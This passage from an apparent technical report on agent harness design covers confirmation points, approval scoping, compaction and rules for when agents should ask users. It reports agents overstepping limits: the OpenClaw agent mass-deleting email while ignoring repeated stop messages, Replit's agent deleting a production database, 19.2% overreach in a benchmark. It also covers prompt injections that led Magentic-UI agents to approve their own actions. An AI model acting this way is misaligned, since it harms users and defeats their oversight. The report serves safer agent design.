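| GPT-5 | 74.8 → 69.6 | 50.7 → 42.0 | 24.9 → 28.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 71.0 → 63.5 | 50.0 → 49.3 | 41.5 → 41.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.8 → 66.7 | 45.3 → 40.7 | 38.1 → 37.1 |

Forced thinking lowered the score in 10 of the 15 cases. Li and colleagues attribute part of the drop to what the agent leaves out of its messages, which was also the problem in the missing-breakfast example. In one run, a customer wanted to cancel one item, a garden hose, from a larger order. The agent without the tool explained that it could only cancel the entire order, and the customer decided to keep it. The agent with the tool noted the request privately, then asked the customer to confirm the reason for cancelling. The customer said yes without knowing that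 the other items would be cancelled too.

To test this explanation, Li and colleagues inserted the missing information into failed runs, just before the customer's last decision. The agent's next change to the order was correct more often than when they inserted extra words or the agent's private reasoning instead.

All of this concerns agents that must write a note before every step, even when there is nothing to think about. Models that decide for themselves when to reason may do better. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, some agents reasoned when they should have used a tool, but the coordinating agent guessed too early and called the wrong tools when its built-in reasoning was off.

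### What prompting still does

Prompts no longer have to teach an agent the loop, but they still affect how the agent behaves in it. Li and colleagues reduced the harm from forced thinking by telling agents to give users the information they needed for their next decision. Prompts also supply facts that training can't, such as a company's refund policy or which folders an agent may change.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5のプロンプティング*, a Japanese-language guide to prompting Claude Fable 5, suggests reconsidering which instructions, tools and guardrails are still necessary with a more capable model. Several recent Claude models may even refuse an instruction common in older prompts, to write out their internal reasoning in the answer, because it looks like an attempt to extract that reasoning.

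### When the result misleads the agent

The model's only information about the outside world is what the tools return. If `search_rooms` returns an empty list, the hotel may be full, or the search may have failed without producing an error. Anthropic's format has a flag for failed calls, but it helps only if the tool detects the failure and the developer's code sets the flag.

Actions that change something are riskier. If the hotel agent's payment call times out, the hotel may still have charged the card. An agent that assumes the payment failed and tries again could pay twice, so it should look up the booking first. The opposite mistake is to read "request received" as "booking changed" and tell the user that the change is done.

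The remedy in both cases is to check the state of the world after acting. In Anthropic's example, a coding agent runs the tests and sees three failures, reads two files, edits one, and runs the tests again to confirm the fix before reporting success. Many tasks have no equivalent of a test suite, though, and an agent can misread the evidence.

Agents also repeat failed steps, as the early ReAct agents did. The harness can detect these loops. When MiniMax had its M2.7 model spend 100 rounds improving its own programming harness, the model added loop detection, among other changes. Together, the changes raised the model's score on the company's internal tests by 30%, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*.

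A tool result can also contain a prompt injection. Structured messages help a little because they mark which text came from a tool. Bolin describes how OpenAI's format ranks instructions by source, with the system's and developer's above the user's. But only training makes the model follow these labels, and Anthropic's format even puts tool results inside a message with the role "user", though in a block of their own. An agent should therefore treat a tool result as evidence about the task, but never as permission to do something.

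### How errors add up, and why agents do better than the sum

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single failure ruins the task, then a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. When p is 95%, the chance of success falls below half at 14 steps and is about 21% at 30 steps. When p is 99%, a 30-step task succeeds about 74% of the time.

This calculation assumes that no agent ever fixes a mistake. Suppose instead that the agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors. A step then ruins the task only with probability (1 − p)(1 − r), and the chance of success becomes

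[1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ.

With p = 0.95, this gives:

| Errors repaired | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 0.6% |
| Half | 47% | 8% |
| Four in five | 74% | 37% |
| 19 in 20 | 93% | 78% |

If an agent makes errors on 5% of its steps, repairing four out of five of them has the same effect as raising the success rate of every step from 95% to 99%. Detecting errors can therefore matter as much as preventing them in long tasks.

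Developers train models to recover from failed tool calls. For DeepTool, He and colleagues deliberately sabotaged a tenth of the tool calls in the first stage of the training data and a fifth in the second. Half the time they corrupted the model's code so that it failed, and half the time they left the code unchanged and returned a false error, such as a timeout. The examples then showed a recovery, so the model learned to diagnose the problem and continue.

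The formula is only a rough guide because errors aren't independent. A wrong assumption stays in the context and can cause errors in later steps. But failures also tend to cluster in hard tasks, leaving fewer in the easy ones. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-5 completed 74.8% of the shop tasks without the think tool. If every task were equally hard, it would succeed twice in a row about 56% of the time, but it did so 64.8% of the time.

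Agents can now work for a long time. In tests that MiniMax published in May 2026, M2.7 spent 24 hours on each of 22 machine-learning competitions and did well enough for a medal in 66.6% of them, compared with 75.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. A failed experiment in these tests only uses up time, because only the best version from the whole day counts. Anthropic describes the newer Claude Fable 5 as especially effective on work that would take a person hours, days or weeks. This is advice about where to use the model and doesn't include a success rate, but work that long is far beyond what an agent that couldn't recover from errors could be expected to finish, since its chance of getting n steps right in a row would be pⁿ.

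An agent can't repair some errors even if it notices them. Once the hotel agent has paid for a non-refundable room, for example, r is zero for that step. Confirmation points are therefore most useful before irreversible actions, and much less useful before a search that the agent can run again.

### Making room by summarising

A long run eventually fills the context window. Most harnesses handle this with compaction, which replaces older text with a summary. Anthropic's version runs automatically near the limit and is meant to keep recent exchanges and key decisions. OpenAI's also returns an encrypted item that carries over some of the model's understanding of the conversation, so a developer can't read everything that was kept. MiniMax used a cruder method in its web search tests, dropping all the model's replies and tool results once they took up more than 30% of the maximum context.

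A summary can keep the hotel user's spending limit but lose what the limit meant. If the summary includes only "budget: £150", the agent may again read this as a limit on the new charge and consider the £153 room with breakfast affordable.

Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost during compaction, and an instruction to ask before acting can be lost as easily as any other. An agent running on the open-source program OpenClaw apparently lost such an instruction before it deleted emails from its user's inbox in early 2026. Anthropic recommends putting lasting rules in a file that the harness adds to every request. A rule about payments or deletions still belongs in the harness's own code, where compaction can't remove it.

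## Where the agent stops to ask the user

In the hotel task, the agent asks the user to confirm after the model has written the call to `change_booking` but before the harness runs it and charges the £24.

### What happens during the pause

The harness loop shown earlier had a function called `allowed`. With a confirmation point, that part of the loop expands into something like this:

```
check(call):
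    decision = rule(call)            # run, block or ask
    if decision is run:
        return run(call)
    if decision is block:
        return "blocked by a rule"
    answer = show_to_user(call)
    if answer is approve:
        return run(call)             # the same call, unchanged
    if answer is edit:
        return check(edited call)
    return "rejected" + the user's reason
```

Whatever `check` returns goes into the context as the observation for that turn, and the model continues from there.

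Edits need more care. If the user adds breakfast to the booking, the total rises to £153, so the harness has to check the new call against the £150 limit and at least point out the conflict. The observation should also mention the edit, because the context still contains the model's original call. Some designs don't allow edits. In the action check in Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype with editable plans, the user can only approve or reject. Mozannar and colleagues report that four of the 12 people who tried it asked for a third option.

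The harness also has to show the user what the call will do. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting outside tools to agents. Its *Tools* page (2026) recommends showing the user a tool's inputs before the call is sent, so that a mistake or an attack doesn't leak private data. This is safer than relying on the model's own description, such as "I'll update your booking now", which can omit or misstate something. But the inputs may not be enough. The hotel call contains `breakfast=false`, while the refund terms appear only in an earlier search result, so a good description has to draw on both.

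### Why the approval has to fit one exact call

Suppose the hotel user approves the £24 charge 25 minutes after seeing it, but the hotel held the room for only 20 minutes. If the harness just adds "yes" to the conversation and runs the model again, the model may find another room and write a new call that charges £45. The user agreed to change the booking, but not at that price. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error, because something changes between the check and the action.

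To prevent it, the harness can save the call that the user saw and run only the saved copy. If the approval comes from another device, the harness can compute a fingerprint of the call,

h = H(tool name, arguments),

where H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that almost certainly changes if the text does. The harness attaches h to the request for approval and runs a call only if its fingerprint matches. Each approval should also work only once and expire after a while, or a retry could charge the card twice.

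Saving the call doesn't protect the user if the hotel raises its price in the meantime. The call should therefore include the most the user agreed to pay, such as `max_charge=24`, and the hotel's server should refuse to charge more.

MCP also lets a tool's server start the pause by answering a call with "input required" and a form for the user to fill in. The harness then sends the call again with the user's answers and any token the server supplied. The protocol treats the two calls as separate requests with no shared session, so it is safer for the server to compare their arguments before it acts on the answers.

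The agent must not be able to approve its own actions. Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 24 attacks, including prompt injections and fake login pages, and none worked with the normal protections on. When they turned the protections off, the agent followed injected text, logged in to its own web interface and approved its own actions.

### Where a pause can go

| Place | What the user decides | In the hotel task |
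|---|---|---|
| After the plan | Whether the approach is right | Search only the Station Hotel, and ask before paying |
| Before a single action | Whether this call should run | Change the booking and charge £24 |
| At the sandbox boundary | Whether the agent may reach something new | Open another hotel's website |
| At a login or payment form | Whether to provide a password or card details | Enter the card's security code |
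| When the agent is blocked | How to continue | Raise the limit, because no room fits it |
| At the end | Whether to accept the result | Compare the new booking with the request |

If the agent pauses early, mistakes are easy to fix, but the user has less information to base a decision on. For example, when the agent presents its plan, neither it nor the user knows yet that the cheaper room is non-refundable.

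Pauses at the sandbox boundary are comparatively easy to enforce, because the harness only has to check where the agent is going, not what it will do there. Magentic-UI, by Mozannar and colleagues, lets the user list the websites the agent may visit. For any other site, it asks for approval and shows the exact address, the page title and the agent's reason for going there. The address is the most useful of these, since anyone can give a fake page a convincing title.

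At a login or payment form, users can complete the step themselves instead of approving the agent's action. Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025, controlled a web browser using screenshots and a virtual mouse and keyboard. In its takeover mode, the user typed passwords and card details directly into the browser, and Operator took no screenshots while they typed. The model therefore never received these details and couldn't pass them on later.

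Operator also had a watch mode for sites where mistakes could do more harm, such as email services. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the agent paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page, and continued once they came back. ChatGPT agent, released six months later, switched to the same mode when it entered a sensitive place, such as an email or bank account, and stayed in it for the rest of the run. Watch mode doesn't ask the user anything, and a user can have the page open without paying attention to it.

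An agent that is blocked may need information, a password or help with a CAPTCHA. Magentic-UI's coordinating agent treats the user as another member of its team and has a short description of what the user can do. According to that description, it should try the other members first and ask the user only if they fail. Mozannar and colleagues settled on this wording by trying out the system, because they had no way to measure when it was right to interrupt the user. Trying everything else first is fine when a search fails, but it is a bad approach when the agent could get past the block by cancelling one of the user's bookings.

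A check at the end works best if the agent hasn't yet done anything irreversible. A coding agent can make its changes in a copy of the project, so the user can read them all and discard them if necessary. In the hotel task, the user can discover at the end that breakfast is missing, but can't recover a non-refundable payment.

### Approving once, for a session or for good

Most users don't want to approve the same harmless command 30 times, so many agents offer a way to approve more than one call.

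| Approval covers | What the user accepts | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This call only | The arguments on the screen | The next identical call needs another answer |
| This session | All calls of a certain kind until the session ends | A later call may serve a different purpose |
| A class of calls | Every call that fits a pattern, in future sessions too | The pattern may cover more than the user had in mind |

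Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent that it may always run `npm test`, a common command for testing a project. The command runs whatever the project's settings file defines as its tests. If the agent can edit that file, the programmer has in effect approved any command the agent puts there.

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. They object that "always allow" buttons and session-wide approvals only widen what an agent may do, and they found no product with a systematic way to narrow it again. They cite Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database (the live data behind a working service) in July 2025. They trace the deletion to settings that let the agent write to production systems during a development task.

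Broad approvals are easier to justify when they have limits. An approval such as "Spend up to £150 in total on this booking, today" saves the user several questions, and a program can enforce each limit. "Always allow payments" saves only slightly more questions.

### Asking because the prompt requires it

The easiest way to make an agent stop is to write "ask me before you act" in its instructions. This works only if the model has the instruction in its context and follows it.

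In February 2026, this went wrong for Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, who was using the open-source agent program OpenClaw to sort email. Yue had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue explained that this had worked well on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the instruction got lost.

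The agent then started deleting emails in bulk. A screenshot shows Yue asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, telling it to stop at 6:01 and 6:02, and writing "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept running commands. One command, with the comment "Nuclear option", was meant to delete every email from before 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Yue couldn't stop the agent from a phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. According to *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026), Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake", and the post got close to 10 million views.

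The compaction explanation is Yue's own. It is plausible because compaction is known to drop early instructions, but a screenshot can't show what was in the model's context at the time. The only safeguard against the deletions was a sentence in the prompt, with no program to block them. A test on a small inbox could not reveal a failure that depended on the inbox being large.

The stop messages failed for a separate reason. A chat message has no effect until the harness adds it to the model's context and the model responds to it. A stop button should instead signal the harness directly, so that the harness can end the loop without running the model again.

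Keeping the rule in a file that the harness adds to every request, as Anthropic recommends, would protect it from compaction, but the model would still have to follow the rule. Products such as Claude Code and Cursor rely on the model to obey these files, which Wang and colleagues compare to "asking the agent to promise to behave", because a prompt injection may have compromised that same model.

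Still, written instructions can include requests that would be very hard to program, such as "check with me before writing to anyone who might be upset about the reorganisation". They are a reasonable way to get an agent to ask extra questions, as long as nothing serious depends on the agent asking.

### Training the model to ask

A developer can also train the model to ask before certain kinds of action, so that users don't have to tell it to. OpenAI did this with Operator, after testing a version without safeguards on 100 typical tasks, such as making purchases and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes, but the other five were harder to undo or potentially serious. Those five included an email sent to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

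OpenAI then aimed for a model that asks the user before it finalises anything that affects the outside world, such as an order or an email. The test had 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases where it should have. If each task called for one confirmation, it missed about 49.

In May 2025, OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model, o3, with additional training on when to confirm and when to refuse. The score on the same test rose to 94%, according to OpenAI (2025). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) then gave somewhat different figures for both versions:

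| Agent | Score in Operator's reports | Score in ChatGPT agent's report |
|---|---|---|
| Operator with GPT-4o | 92% | 90.8% |
| Operator with o3 | 94% | 92.1% |
| ChatGPT agent | – | 91.0% |

The test or its scoring probably changed, so the 91.0% can be compared only with the other figures in its column. ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation about as reliably as Operator had. OpenAI considers ChatGPT agent's score an underestimate, because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test.

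The scores were much higher for the most serious actions. ChatGPT agent asked before 100% of financial transactions, 100% of permission changes (on shared documents, for example) and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks these figures are based on, so it is hard to tell how much a perfect score means. Operator with o3 also asked before every financial transaction in its test.

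The difference between asking before 92% of risky actions and asking before 99.9% matters more over a long task. If misses were independent, an agent with a 92% rate would ask before all of ten risky actions 43% of the time, compared with 99% of the time for an agent with a 99.9% rate. In practice, an agent that overlooks one kind of action will probably overlook it every time.

These scores measure recall, the share of necessary questions that the agent asked. Unnecessary questions don't lower recall, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100% even though it would be unusable.

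OpenAI also credits confirmations with cutting the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. This seems optimistic. If risk simply means the share of mistakes that get through, then

reduction = share of mistakes the agent asks about × share of those the user catches.

If the first share is 92%, a 90% reduction requires users to catch about 98% of the mistakes that the agent shows them. One of OpenAI's examples makes this look doubtful. A user asks Operator to delete all emails with a certain label, and Operator replies that it has selected them and asks whether to delete them, without saying how many there are. The user could check the browser but has little reason to, because the question mostly repeats the request.

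One advantage of trained models over fixed rules is that they can use context. A button labelled "Continue" might open the next page on one website and complete a purchase on another. A model that can read the page has a chance of telling these apart.

But that same model also reads any text an attacker has put on the page. Operator was still susceptible to 23% of 31 prompt-injection scenarios that had fooled earlier versions, and the o3 version to 20%. An agent that follows a hidden instruction to send an email may also follow one to skip the confirmation request. OpenAI therefore added a separate monitor that paused Operator when something on the screen looked suspicious, and trained the agent to refuse some tasks, including bank transfers.

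### Enforcing the pause in the harness

A rule in the harness stops the agent whether or not the model outputs a request for confirmation. Coding agents have some of the most detailed rules. Claude Code, for example, sorts its rules into three lists and checks the lists in the order below.

| List | What happens to a matching call | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | The harness refuses it | Reading a file that contains passwords |
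| Ask | The harness waits for the user | `git push`, which uploads changes to a shared project |
| Allow | The harness runs it | `npm test` |

The order in which rules are checked determines which one applies when they conflict. If a user allows the agent to read every file in a project but denies access to the password file, the denial applies. If a call matches no rule, a default applies. For example, the agent may run calls that only read files without asking, but wait for approval before changing anything.

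Neither compaction nor a prompt injection can override these rules. Wang and colleagues contrast a rule that permits reading inside one project folder with having a model judge whether opening a system file is relevant to fixing a web application. A program can check the folder rule instantly and with certainty. Nobody can answer the relevance question definitively without knowing a good deal about the user's computer and how much risk the user accepts.

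Fixed rules are weak because they match what a call looks like, while the user cares about what it does. In Yue's screenshot, the agent was searching and deleting emails by typing terminal commands through one general-purpose tool. A rule about that tool could only stop both searching and deleting, or neither. A rule about the text of the commands could separate them, but there are many ways to write a deletion, including a short script with a harmless name. Listing what may run without asking is therefore safer than listing everything dangerous.

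That caution leads to many more questions. According to Wang and colleagues, a single request to restructure a program's login code can set off dozens, which wears users down. Having a model write better rules doesn't fully solve this. AgentSpec, one system they describe, found only about 71% of the necessary rules.

Labels on tools aren't always reliable either. An MCP tool may come with labels describing its behavior, which a harness could use to run harmless tools without asking the user. But Model Context Protocol requires the harness to treat these labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, since an attacker can label a destructive tool as harmless.

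Despite these problems, 15 of the 21 products that Wang and colleagues surveyed offered approval during the run. Sixteen let users limit what the agent could reach, and 14 let them write rules or instructions for it. Some products have since begun to let a second model give the approval.

### Combining a rule with a model

Magentic-UI uses a fixed rule where the answer is clear and a model where it isn't. Its developers gave every type of action one of three labels:

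| Label | Example | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Always irreversible | Uploading a file | Asks the user |
| Maybe irreversible | Clicking a button | Has a second language model judge whether to ask |
| Never irreversible | Scrolling | Runs the action |

This handles the "Continue" button without asking the user about every click, but it makes the strength of the safeguard depend on how the agent acts. If the hotel agent pays by calling `change_booking`, a developer can label that tool "always irreversible", and the system will ask the user every time. If the agent pays on the hotel's website, the same payment is a click on a button, and whether the system asks depends on the second model's judgement.

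A developer who wants to guarantee that the agent won't pay without the user's approval should therefore give it a separate payment tool and keep it from paying in the browser. Takeover mode has a similar effect, because an agent without the card details can't complete the payment form unless the website has saved the card.

### Five levels of user involvement

Where and how often an agent stops to ask determines the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user, and divides it into five levels named after the user's role. The hotel examples are this report's own.

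| Level | User's role | How the work is divided | In the hotel task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads, and the agent helps on request | The user looks for rooms and has the agent compare their terms |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and act, and the user can take over at any time | The agent searches, and the user picks a room and pays |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for preferences and feedback | The agent asks whether breakfast matters |
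| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only if it is blocked, needs a password or reaches a consequential action | The agent chooses a room and asks before paying |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read a log and switch the agent off | The agent books and pays |

Roughly, the agent asks for clarification at level 3 and for permission at level 4. In Feng and colleagues' example, an agent is writing a report on the economic effects of AI. At level 3 it might ask what the user wants from the report, while at level 4 it has already chosen a format and asks only for approval.

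Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy independently of its capability. A very capable model can work at level 2 if the software keeps bringing the user in, and a simple one can work at level 5 on a narrow task. In practice, capability and autonomy are still connected, because people have less patience for questions from an agent that is nearly always right.

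However, a single level is a crude description of a real product. Feng and colleagues put Operator at level 2, yet its question before a purchase is typical of level 4. The hotel agent searches without asking, asks what the budget covers, and waits for approval before it pays, so it works at three levels within a few minutes. A level for each type of action would be more informative.

They also propose that an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, could certify the highest level at which an agent operates. The tester would first run the agent on a set of tasks without a user, then, if needed, add approvals, advice and closer collaboration in turn until the agent reached a chosen success rate. This measures how much user involvement an agent needs to succeed, but not whether it stops before the right actions. An agent that skips a necessary question could even appear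 to need less help.

A lower level of autonomy isn't automatically safer. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that can do so only after a user clicks "approve". If the click is a formality, the risks are about the same.

### What MCP and EU law require

Model Context Protocol (2025) requires users to understand and explicitly consent to all access to their data and all operations. Software can record a user's click, but it cannot check whether the user understood what they agreed to.

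The current version came out in July 2026, and its page on tools is more specific and less strict. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications ask for confirmation, particularly for sensitive operations. These recommendations use "should", which in technical standards of this kind means developers can depart from them if they have a good reason, whereas "must" marks a requirement. An agent that runs tools without asking can therefore still comply. The protocol also leaves the design of the question to each application.

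MCP couldn't easily enforce more than this, because it governs the messages between the harness and the tool's server, and an ordinary tool call looks the same to the server whether or not a person read it first. *The New MCP Roadmap*, by the protocol's lead maintainers Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), lists agent identity and security for businesses among the priorities for upcoming versions.

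Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

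Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two people usually have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. An agent that books hotels or sorts email would normally fall outside Article 14.

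## Deciding which actions need a question

Neither MCP nor the AI Act gives developers a way to decide which actions need a question. An agent can take hundreds of actions that are harder to classify than a payment, which probably needs one, or a room search, which doesn't. One approach is to weigh the burden of interrupting the user against the loss that the interruption is likely to prevent.

### A rule based on expected cost

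This approach is older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes its use in LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or drafted the appointment without asking.

Each option has one value if the user wants the appointment and another if they don't. The values below are invented examples on Horvitz's scale from 0 to 1.

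| Option | User wants it | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Go ahead | 1.0 | 0 |

If w is the probability that the user wants the appointment, going ahead has an expected value of w, asking has 0.9w + 0.8(1 − w), and doing nothing has 0.4w + 0.9(1 − w). With these numbers, doing nothing is best when w is below 17%, going ahead is best when it is above 89%, and asking is best in between. The thresholds depend on the situation. For example, an unwanted appointment window is more annoying to someone absorbed in other work, so LookOut should be more certain that they want the appointment before it opens one.

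An LLM agent already has a task, so the choice is usually between acting and asking first. Let p be the chance that the action is unwanted, L the loss that the user couldn't undo, d the chance that the user would catch the problem if asked, and c the cost of the interruption. Acting without asking loses pL on average. Asking costs c, and still loses p(1 − d)L because the user sometimes approves a bad action. So asking is better when c + p(1 − d)L < pL, which simplifies to

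p × L × d > c.

This is a simplification in the spirit of Horvitz's analysis, which has no separate term for a user who approves the wrong action. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the hotel booking is wrong, a wrong booking would lose the user £150, and an interruption takes 50p worth of their time and attention.

| Chance that the user catches a bad booking | Expected benefit of asking | Cost | Ask? |
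|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | £2.70 | £0.50 | Yes |
| 0.1 | £0.30 | £0.50 | No |

The booking is equally risky in both rows. Asking an inattentive user isn't worthwhile, but going ahead without asking is still unsafe because the expected loss is £3. The developer would have to block the payment, make it reversible or describe it better. Asking breaks even here if the user catches one bad booking in six, and people who approve agents' actions miss many of the bad ones.

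Making an action reversible also changes whether the agent should ask. If the user can cancel the new booking for a £15 fee, L falls to £15 and the benefit of asking falls to at most 30p, even if the user catches every mistake.

The cost of a question can also include its effect on later questions. If an agent asks thirty routine questions before a payment, they cost £15 at 50p each. If they also make the user so inattentive that d falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the question about the payment loses £2.40 of its value. A developer who applies the rule to each action separately, with the same d every time, will miss this loss.

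### How often agents exceed their authority

The 2% in the example was a guess. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of p by measuring how often agents do things that their instructions don't authorise. The researchers collected 44 real cases and built 286 tasks from them. For each task, they specified the user's instruction, what would count as completing it, and which actions would go beyond it.

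In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and allows it to consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also posts sensitive code on the forum from the user's account. The sandbox didn't block actions like this, in order to see what agents would do without a barrier. Agents could always finish the task without overstepping and ask a simulated user questions at any time.

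Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, three harnesses and two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best setting to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. The harness also affected the rate, which for GPT-5.6 Sol was 13.5% with OpenAI's harness and 18.9% with Anthropic's.

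| Comparison | Runs that exceeded the agent's authority (%) |
|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort / high reasoning effort | 19.3 / 19.1 |
| Overstepping does direct harm / does none | 17.9 / 20.8 |
| Malicious injection / ordinary pressure | 17.6 / 23.5 |
| Agent asked the user before finishing / did not ask | 14.0 / 21.6 |

More reasoning made no overall difference. Ordinary pressure from the user's instructions or the circumstances of the task, with no one meaning harm, led to more overstepping than prompt injection did. Defences against attackers would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

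The last row supports asking, though not conclusively. The agents chose when to ask, so the runs with questions may have differed in other ways. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task, the runs with questions still had about 40% lower odds of overstepping. But their simulated user refused any forbidden action that an agent proposed, so d in the rule was close to 1, higher than it would be with real users.

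The measured rate of 19.2% probably overstates how often agents overstep in everyday use, because the tasks came from known failures and each put some pressure on the agent. Zhang and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them. However, they counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others. Even at a tenth of the measured rate, p would be about 2%.

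The study also reveals a weakness in the rule. Over a third of the overstepping (36.6%) occurred in tasks where it did no direct harm to safety or privacy. For example, an agent might archive a few unimportant emails when the user had asked only for suggestions. If L includes only harm to safety or privacy, it is zero in these tasks, and the rule never recommends asking, even though the user wanted to make the decision. A developer can add the user's loss of control to L, or treat some limits as fixed regardless of the expected loss. Fixed limits seem better for anything the user has explicitly forbidden.

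### Choosing between executing, asking and refusing

A single rule for when to ask also doesn't cover actions that the agent shouldn't take even if the user approves them. In *Safety Sentry*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to sort each proposed tool call into one of three groups before the harness runs it. The model's input is the user's request, the earlier steps, the proposed call and any note about the user's preferences.

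| Decision | When it applies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Execute | The effect is contained and the target is clear | Reading a record, adding one label to a ticket |
| Ask | The action may be fine, but the request doesn't settle it | A payment with no amount, two files with the same name, permission that someone else passed on |
| Refuse | The action is unacceptable whatever the user wants | Leaking internal data, deleting audit records, stealing a password |

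Some actions belong in the middle group even when the agent has all the information it needs. For example, the agent should check with the user one last time before making a large payment or messaging the whole company, although the user seems to have authorised it.

The model produces a probability for each decision. If "refuse" is the most likely, the call doesn't run. Otherwise, the program looks only at the other two probabilities and calculates

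q = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask)).

The agent runs the call if q reaches a threshold τ and asks the user otherwise. Suppose the model gives 60% to executing, 30% to asking and 10% to refusing. Then q is 0.67, so the agent asks if the threshold is 0.68 but runs the call if it is 0.38. A developer can therefore make the same model more or less cautious without retraining it. In the tests, the best balance between the two kinds of mistake came at a threshold of 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system.

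The value q measures how strongly the model favours the label "execute" over the label "ask", not the chance that the user wants the action. Because the training labels already contain a judgement about how serious each action is, the method does not need to estimate p and L separately. However, its decisions depend on the people who wrote the labelling rules.

Chen and colleagues tested the model on 1,436 proposed actions. The over-asking rate below is the share of harmless actions that the model asked the user about, and the under-asking rate is the share of doubtful actions that it allowed without asking.

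| Model | Correct (%) | Over-asking (%) | Under-asking (%) | Harmful actions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 92.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 14.8 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.0 | 8.7 | 29.5 | 69.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8 | 8.3 | 27.5 | 52.0 |
| The same small model before training | 52.0 | 23.0 | 47.0 | 56.1 |

Safety Sentry had an advantage in this comparison because it was the only one of these models trained on thousands of labels made with the same rules as the test. Its lead shrank on an email service that it had not seen in training, where it got 85.4% right and Claude Opus 4.7 got 80.8%. It also asked for confirmation of 16.5% of the harmless actions there. Still, the improvement over the untrained model is large, and Safety Sentry took only about 1.6 seconds to check a step, while the agent took 3.8 seconds to produce one.

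The right decision can depend on the note about the user's preferences, since one person may want to confirm every change to a record while another has already approved that kind of change. On actions where the note reversed the right decision, Safety Sentry got 87.0% right, almost as many as without the note, while Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 72.5% to 56.5%. Safety Sentry had more trouble with out-of-date or contradictory notes, letting 12% of doubtful actions through. An old note that says "no need to ask about refunds" can cause much the same trouble as a permanent "always allow" button.

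### When a clarification question is worth asking

The expected-cost rule assumes that the agent has an action ready and the user can say yes or no. When the agent is instead unsure what the user wants, a question is worth asking if the answer might lead the agent to a better action.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this into a procedure. The agent lists what the user might mean and gives each meaning θ a probability b(θ). If action a has the value U(θ, a) when the user means θ, the best the agent can do without asking is

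V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a).

It then considers the possible answers y to a question. Each would change its probabilities to b_y and might change which action is best. The value of the question is

Σ P(y) V(b_y) − V(b),

and the agent asks only if this exceeds the cost c. With several possible questions, it picks the one with the highest value after subtracting the cost, and repeats this after each answer.

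In the hotel example, the agent is unsure what the user's £150 limit covers. Suppose it puts 70% on the full cost and 30% on the new charge alone. Without asking, it should choose the room without breakfast, which fits the limit either way. If the limit covers only the new charge, the agent could book the room with breakfast, which the user would value at £6 more. The question is then worth 0.3 × £6 = £1.80, more than the 50p it costs. If the user would gain only £1 from the better room, the question is worth 30p, and the agent should book without asking, even though it is still uncertain.

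*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states that a question has no positive information value if no answer would change the agent's beliefs, its authorisation or the value of what it could do next. An agent may therefore need to ask for permission even when it is sure of the answer, because the answer would change its authorisation. For example, an agent that is confident the user would agree to a non-refundable room still doesn't have their agreement.

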